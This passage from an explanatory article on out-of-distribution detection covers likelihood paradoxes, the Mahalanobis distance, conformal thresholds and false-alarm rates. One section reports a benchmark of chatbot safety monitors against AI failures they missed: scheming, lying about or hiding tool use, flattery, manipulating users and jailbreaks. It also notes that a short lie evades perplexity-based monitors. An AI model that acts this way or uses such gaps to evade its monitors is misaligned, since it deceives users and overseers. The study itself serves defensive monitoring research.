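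The car had two other safeguards that didn't depend on Uber's classifications. One was the human operator, who was looking down for most of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because of distraction by a personal phone. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against their overreliance on automation; the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs; and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

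The other safeguard was Volvo's factory-installed emergency braking, which Uber had switched off during automated driving, partly because Volvo's radar could interfere with Uber's. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements and found that its system would have avoided the crash in 17 and slowed the impact to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but in a separate track test, the system could also avoid the collision or greatly reduce the car's speed.

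After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequencies so that Volvo's braking could stay on. The updated software also kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and could predict that pedestrians might cross anywhere.

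## Can a separate detector catch what the model hides?

Volvo's emergency brakes could have helped in Tempe because they didn't depend on Uber's classifications. An out-of-distribution detector can back up a learned model in a similar way. Many detectors are less independent than those brakes, though, because they use the main model's confidence or internal features. Others, like the reconstruction methods in factory inspection, use a separate model of what normal inputs look like.

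### Confidence and distance

The simplest detector raises an alarm when a classifier's highest class probability is low. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a low probability only means the model does not strongly favor one of the classes it was trained on. A familiar photograph can also get a low probability if it contains several objects. When the researchers used this probability to separate such photographs from unfamiliar ones, the AUROC was only about 0.6.

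Classifiers are also often confident about unfamiliar inputs. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs may label an aeroplane a cat with high confidence if the plane has a feature that distinguishes cats from dogs. Across 14 models trained on ImageNet, confidence thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar pictures also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

Another kind of detector measures how far an input's internal features are from those of the training data. The usual measure is the *Mahalanobis distance*:

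d(x)² = min over c of (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

Here *h*(*x*) is the list of features that a late layer computes for the input, μ_c is the average list for class *c*, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the features normally vary. Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 10 and 1. A departure of 5 from the average adds 25/100 = 0.25 to the squared distance in the first feature and 25/1 = 25 in the second, so the same departure counts as a hundred times more suspicious in the feature that normally varies less.

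A detector that uses the model's features works only if those features differ between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used the Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs as unfamiliar. The AUROC was 0.537, barely above chance, because training had never required the network to learn what separates a dog from a cat.

To test how well a detector could do at best with the model's features, researchers trained a linear classifier on features from both familiar and unfamiliar images. A real detector would not have the unfamiliar images to train on. Even with the largest model, the classifier's AUROC on a hard set of unfamiliar images was more than 5 points below perfect. The researchers call this error irreducible, although a nonlinear detector might reduce it. Measuring distance only along the most useful directions in the features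 raised the AUROC by over 10 points on average, but the best directions for one set of unfamiliar images worked badly for others.

Developers can also add an "anything else" class and train the model on examples of it. Li and colleagues did this with a classifier for keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The classifier then recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines.

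### House numbers that look more normal than animals

A generative model of the inputs seems to avoid these problems because it doesn't use the main model. Many generative models can calculate a *likelihood*, the probability density they give to an input, so an engineer could reject inputs with a low likelihood.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that detecting unfamiliar inputs by their low likelihood can fail badly. They trained Glow, a generative model that calculates exact densities, on the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10, then tested it on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They measured bits per dimension, the negative base-2 logarithm of the density divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 pictures averaged 3.464 and house numbers 2.389.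 Over an image's 3,072 values, the difference adds up to about 3,300 bits, so the model gave a typical house number a density about 2^3300 times that of a typical animal or vehicle.

The same thing happened with two other kinds of generative model, and with a model trained on images of clothing and tested on handwritten digits. Averaging five Glow models made almost no difference. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood. The effect didn't occur in reverse, though, as a model trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 pictures a lower likelihood than house numbers.

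The researchers explain this by the spread of the pixel values. House numbers have about the same average values as CIFAR-10 pictures but vary less around them. For a single value with the same average in both datasets, the expected difference in log density is approximately

½ × (curvature of log p) × (variance of new data − variance of training data)

The log-density of a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 has a curvature of −1. If the new data have the same mean as the training data but a standard deviation of 0.5, their variance is 0.25, and their average log-likelihood is higher by ½ × (−1) × (0.25 − 1) = 0.375 per value. Over 3,072 independent values, the difference is 1,152. The new data are more likely than the training data because they stay closer to the mean. As this explanation predicts, making images greyer raised their likelihood.

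### Typical sets

A model can give house numbers a high likelihood but never generate any. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggest that density is the wrong thing to check. In the Gaussian example, the most likely single image is plain grey, with every value at the average, but random images from that distribution practically never look like it. Their squared distance from the grey image is about 3,072, give or take 78, so they lie in a thin shell around it, called the *typical set*. The grey image has a far higher density than any point in the shell, but the shell has so much more volume than the region near the grey image that it contains nearly all the probability.

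Their test therefore flags an input whose log likelihood is far from the training average in either direction. Images with a standard deviation of 0.5 have a squared distance of about 768, far below the normal range, so the test would flag them. It detected several of the difficult image collections, but results for the same pair of collections varied drastically between generative models.

An unfamiliar image can also have a typical likelihood. A checkerboard of +1 and −1 has a squared distance of exactly 3,072, so it passes the test. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves a general version of this problem. Practically any score calculated from a single input does no better than chance on some unfamiliar distribution, even if the detector uses the exact training distribution. Designers therefore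 have to decide which kinds of unfamiliar input matter.

### Estimation error

Zhang and colleagues blame the model instead. They argue that the true distribution behind CIFAR-10 would never produce a house number, so a correct model would give house numbers zero density. They admit that nobody can test this assumption.

A very small error would be enough to cause the paradox. Suppose there are a million equally likely familiar images and 10,000 impossible ones, and a model wrongly spreads 1% of the total probability evenly over the impossible ones. Each impossible image then has a probability of 0.01/10,000, or one in a million, while each familiar image has slightly less, 0.99 in a million. The model ranks every impossible image above every familiar one, but 99% of the images it generates are still familiar. With only 100 impossible images, moving about 0.01% of the probability would have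 the same effect, and a user might never see one.

In support of this view, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to give low likelihoods to particular unfamiliar images, and its likelihoods on familiar images did not get worse. A model can therefore fit the training data just as well without making this mistake, but the fix required examples of the unfamiliar images. They also suggest that the typicality test works because it compensates for the model's errors. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) reports that a model trained on clothing images gave its own generated samples notably lower likelihoods than unfamiliar images, which fits both explanations.

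### Would a perfect density be enough?

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that likelihood would be unreliable even without estimation error, because a density depends on how the data are described. Suppose a factory makes square plates whose sides are equally likely to have any length from 1 to 3 cm. Every plate has the same density, 0.5, if we describe it by side length. If we describe it by area instead, a plate with side *s* has a density of 0.5/(2*s*), which is 0.25 for the smallest plate and about 0.08 for the largest. The largest plate now has a third of the smallest plate's density and so looks less normal, although the plates have not changed.

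Le Lan and Dinh show that a suitable change in how inputs are represented can give them all the same density, so neither a likelihood threshold nor a typicality test can detect anomalies. Another change can reverse the inputs' ranking by density. They conclude that engineers must state their assumptions about anomalies instead of relying on density to define them.

Zhang and colleagues reply that an impossible input stays impossible however it is described. A 5 cm plate, for example, has zero density whether plates are described by length or by area. The dispute is therefore about whether unfamiliar inputs are impossible under the training distribution or only rare. A perfect model could reliably reject house numbers if they are impossible, but there is no such guarantee for a rare but sound component, or for a rare defect that also appears in the training data.

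A ratio of two densities does not depend on how the plate is described. An engineer can divide a plate's density under a model of faulty plates by its density under the normal model. Switching from length to area changes both densities by the same factor, which cancels. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists such ratios among the proposed repairs, along with corrections for image complexity. But the engineer has to supply the model of faulty plates, and a ratio designed for one kind of fault may miss another.

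Improving the density model doesn't necessarily help either. Li and colleagues fitted Gaussians to an ImageNet classifier's features, then deliberately made the fit worse by replacing the measured covariances with a generic one. Detection of unfamiliar images improved steadily as the fit got worse.

### The Invisible Gorilla effect

In a psychology experiment, people counting basketball passes between players in white often failed to notice a person in a black gorilla suit. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, found a similar effect in OOD detectors. Most of the 40 methods they tested on 7 benchmarks were worse at detecting an unfamiliar object if it did not resemble what the main model had learned to look for.

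Their clearest example is a classifier that judges whether skin lesions are malignant. The researchers trained it on photographs without ink marks, then tested whether detectors noticed ink. The lesions are reddish brown, and the Mahalanobis distance detected red ink better than black ink, with an AUROC 31.5% higher, though a person would probably find black ink on skin at least as obvious. Missing the ink matters because the classifier's accuracy fell by about 9 percentage points on images with black ink and 20 points on images with purple ink.

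Feature-based detectors dropped the most, by an average of 7.1 points across the skin benchmarks, compared with 1.5 points for confidence-based detectors. Most of the drop came from ink. On photographs with colour charts at the edge, feature-based detectors dropped by only about 2 points on average. The effect remained when the researchers recoloured the charts digitally, so it doesn't come from other differences between the photographs.

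A test with chest X-rays gives stronger evidence that the main model's task is responsible. The heart is bright in a normal X-ray. With a classifier trained to recognise enlarged hearts, bright squares were easier to detect than dark ones, by about 6 points. When the researchers darkened the hearts in the training images and retrained the classifier, dark squares were the easier ones to detect, by about 4 points.

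The researchers trace the effect to the covariance in the Mahalanobis formula. Differences in the marks' colour mostly appeared along directions in which the features of familiar images already varied a lot. The formula gives less weight to departures in those directions, like the departure of 5 in the variable feature above. Removing the five most colour-sensitive directions reduced the gap for several detectors. The researchers found those directions using colour charts, and the correction carried over to ink, but they had to know beforehand that colour was the problem.

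Detectors that don't use the main model can still be affected, and some had drops of more than 10 points. The only method with no drop on any of the three skin tests used a diffusion model to reconstruct the image and measured how much the pixels differed from the original. The effect applies only to objects that are hard to detect, and large colour charts were easy to find in any colour.

### Language-model failures that the monitor never saw

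Developers often check a chatbot's conversations with a *guard model*, a language model trained to classify them as safe or unsafe. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests whether OOD detectors can help when a chatbot misbehaves in a way that the guard model was not trained on. Existing guard models have been trained on so many known failures that it is hard to find a new one, so the researchers trained their own on about 85,000 conversations that left out seven kinds of failure, then tested it on those seven. The benchmark is called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution).

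They combined the guard model with two OOD detectors. One was the Mahalanobis distance of the guard model's internal features. The other was *perplexity*, a measure of how surprising the words of a conversation are to a language model trained on safe conversations. The combined score was

guard score + λ × OOD score

where λ was as large as possible without making the monitor worse at catching familiar failures. Every monitor's threshold let it flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. The table gives the share of unsafe conversations caught, using the 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2:

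| Unsafe conversations | Guard model alone | With Mahalanobis | With Mahalanobis and perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Writing insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery and agreement | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
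| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |

Feng and colleagues report average recalls of 38.8%, 44.8% and 45.7% for the three monitors across both familiar and new kinds of failure. For the seven new kinds alone, the averages are 31.3%, 38.1% and 39.2%. The OOD detectors therefore improve recall slightly more on new failures than they do overall, but from a lower starting point.

The gains are uneven. With both detectors, the monitor was useless for catching insecure code and lies about tools, which it flagged less often than ordinary safe conversations. The researchers found that perplexity works when many words are unusual, as in a gushing reply. A lie about a failed tool may take up one short sentence, which hardly affects perplexity averaged over the whole conversation.

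An ensemble of five guard models did no better than one, because its members' scores were highly correlated. Larger guard models caught more, but a 1.5-billion-parameter model with out-of-distribution (OOD) detection worked at least as well as a guard model about 20 times larger without it.

Adding the Mahalanobis distance also caused false alarms on harmless but unfamiliar conversations. The researchers translated safe conversations into Swahili, which the guard model had not seen in its safety training. The guard model alone flagged none of them, but with the distance added, it flagged 98.4%. After the researchers added just 20 Swahili conversations to the data used to calculate the distance, the rate fell to 7.6%, and recall on the unsafe conversations stayed the same. The repair is easy, but someone must first notice the problem and check that the conversations are harmless. Swahili translation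 was the only harmless change tested, and a public chatbot would receive many other kinds of harmless but unfamiliar input.

### Should a monitor look for unfamiliar inputs or errors?

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that a monitor should catch the main model's mistakes rather than unfamiliar inputs, because the model may handle an unfamiliar input correctly and still fail on a familiar one. In one of the paper's examples, an image classifier was right about 93.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs and 80.4% of brightened ones. If a monitor rejected all the brightened photographs as unfamiliar, about four in five of those rejections would be unnecessary.

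They also simulated a perfect OOD detector, using labels that recorded which images were unfamiliar, and measured how many of the classifier's errors it would catch. When the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, it still missed more than 7% of the errors in most tests, because those errors were on familiar images. It did worse on blurred or brightened images and on adversarial ones.

A perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector would miss a much larger share of the errors in a system that rarely receives new kinds of object. Suppose 100 of 10,000 photographs show new kinds of object, and the classifier mislabels about 6.3% of the other 9,900, which show familiar ones. It makes 100 unavoidable errors on the new objects and about 624 on the familiar ones. The detector would catch only the first 100, or about 14% of all errors.

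Developers still have a reason to look for unfamiliar inputs. They can measure the error rate on familiar photographs before they release a system and decide whether it is acceptable, but they can't do this for a kind of input they didn't anticipate.

In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) trained a monitor to predict directly whether YOLOv8, a program that finds objects in images, has missed a person. The monitor learned from photographs labelled by whether YOLOv8 had found everyone in them. It compares YOLOv8's internal features with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision model, and rejects the image if the two don't match well.

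The monitor raised the share of people found in the accepted images from 64.3% to 84.5%, at a threshold meant to reject 5% of the images in which YOLOv8 had found everyone. Three ordinary OOD detectors reached about 65%, though they were at a disadvantage because they had learned only from images without errors. A simpler monitor trained with the same labels on DINO's features reached 69.1%, so the labels alone don't explain the improvement. These figures exclude the rejected images, in which a person or another system still has to find the people.

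The monitor was much less useful on unfamiliar kinds of image, such as cartoons, tattoos and bad weather. It raised the average share of people found in these images from 29.1% to 34.2%, and two of the ordinary OOD detectors did better on sketches. The paper's conclusion gives 85% for both familiar and new kinds of image, but its results support that figure only for familiar ones. Learning from past errors helped most with errors of the same kind, so a monitor like this can't fully replace an OOD detector.

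### Setting the threshold

Whatever a detector measures, engineers need to choose a threshold. *Conformal calibration* does this without assuming anything about the shape of the scores. The engineer collects scores for *M* familiar inputs that the detector did not train on, sorts them from lowest to highest, and uses the score at position

k = ⌈(M + 1)(1 − α)⌉

as the threshold, where α is the acceptable false-alarm rate and the brackets mean rounding up. *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation* (2026) uses this rule to flag inputs outside a generative model's training data. With 99 scores and α = 5%, *k* is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the detector raises an alarm for any score above the 95th smallest.

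The rule works because the score of a new familiar input is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking with the 99 old scores. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, which has a 5% probability. This requires the old and new inputs to be *exchangeable*, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order.

The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the sets of 99 scores the engineer might have collected. An unlucky set can give a threshold with an actual rate of 7% or more. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) develops stricter thresholds that, with high probability, keep the false-alarm rate within the limit for the particular set collected, but these thresholds sometimes catch fewer anomalies.

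Engineers have to calibrate a robot's failure detector on whole runs rather than single steps. If each of 100 steps had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, more than 99% of normal runs would have at least one. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) therefore calibrates on the highest score from each successful run.

Calibrating a detector to a 5% false-alarm rate doesn't guarantee that it will catch anything. A detector that gives every input a random score can be calibrated to the same rate, and it will catch only 5% of the dangers. To limit missed dangers, engineers have to calibrate on examples of the danger, as *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) does for fires. They can't do this for a danger that nobody has seen yet.

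The limit on false alarms also fails when ordinary inputs change, as it did with the Swahili conversations in the MOOD tests. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) acknowledges a milder version of this problem, in which its guarantee holds only approximately when a robot attempts tasks outside the calibration data. The same caution applies to UNISafe's threshold, which also came from familiar data.

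### Why most alarms can be false

Most alarms were false in the earlier example, where two of 82 parts were defective, and real dangers are often much rarer than that. Suppose one input in 10,000 is dangerous, and the detector catches 90% of dangerous inputs but also flags 5% of safe ones. Out of a million inputs, 100 are dangerous, and the detector catches 90 of them. It also flags 49,995 of the 999,900 safe inputs. Only 90 of the 50,085 alarms are real, about one in 556.

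An alarm is still informative, since it makes a danger about 18 times as likely as before. But someone who checks hundreds of false alarms for every real one may stop taking them seriously, a problem that Zimmermann and colleagues call alarm fatigue. Catching every danger would barely help, because one alarm in about 501 would then be real. Reducing false alarms makes a much bigger difference:

| False-alarm rate | Alarms per million inputs | Share of alarms that are real |
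|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,085 | 1 in 556 |
| 1% | 10,089 | 1 in 112 |
| 0.1% | 1,090 | 1 in 12 |
| 0.01% | 190 | about 1 in 2 |

The table assumes the detector catches 90% of dangers at every rate, but a stricter threshold would normally catch fewer. A 0.01% rate is also hard to verify, since the conformal rule needs scores from at least 9,999 familiar inputs to set a threshold for it.

Benchmarks often hide this problem. *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (2020) notes that real anomalies are usually very rare, but anomalies make up more than half of some test series. If half of all inputs were dangerous, about 95% of the same detector's alarms would be real.

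A system can tolerate more false alarms if its response to them causes little disruption, such as slowing a robot down or repeating a measurement. It can also send every alarm to a second detector before involving a person. If that detector also catches 90% of dangers with a 5% false-alarm rate, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first detector's, about 2,500 false alarms and 81 real ones remain, so one alarm in 32 is real. The second detector also misses nine dangers that the first one caught. The improvement would be smaller if both detectors used the same features, because they would tend to raise the same false alarms.
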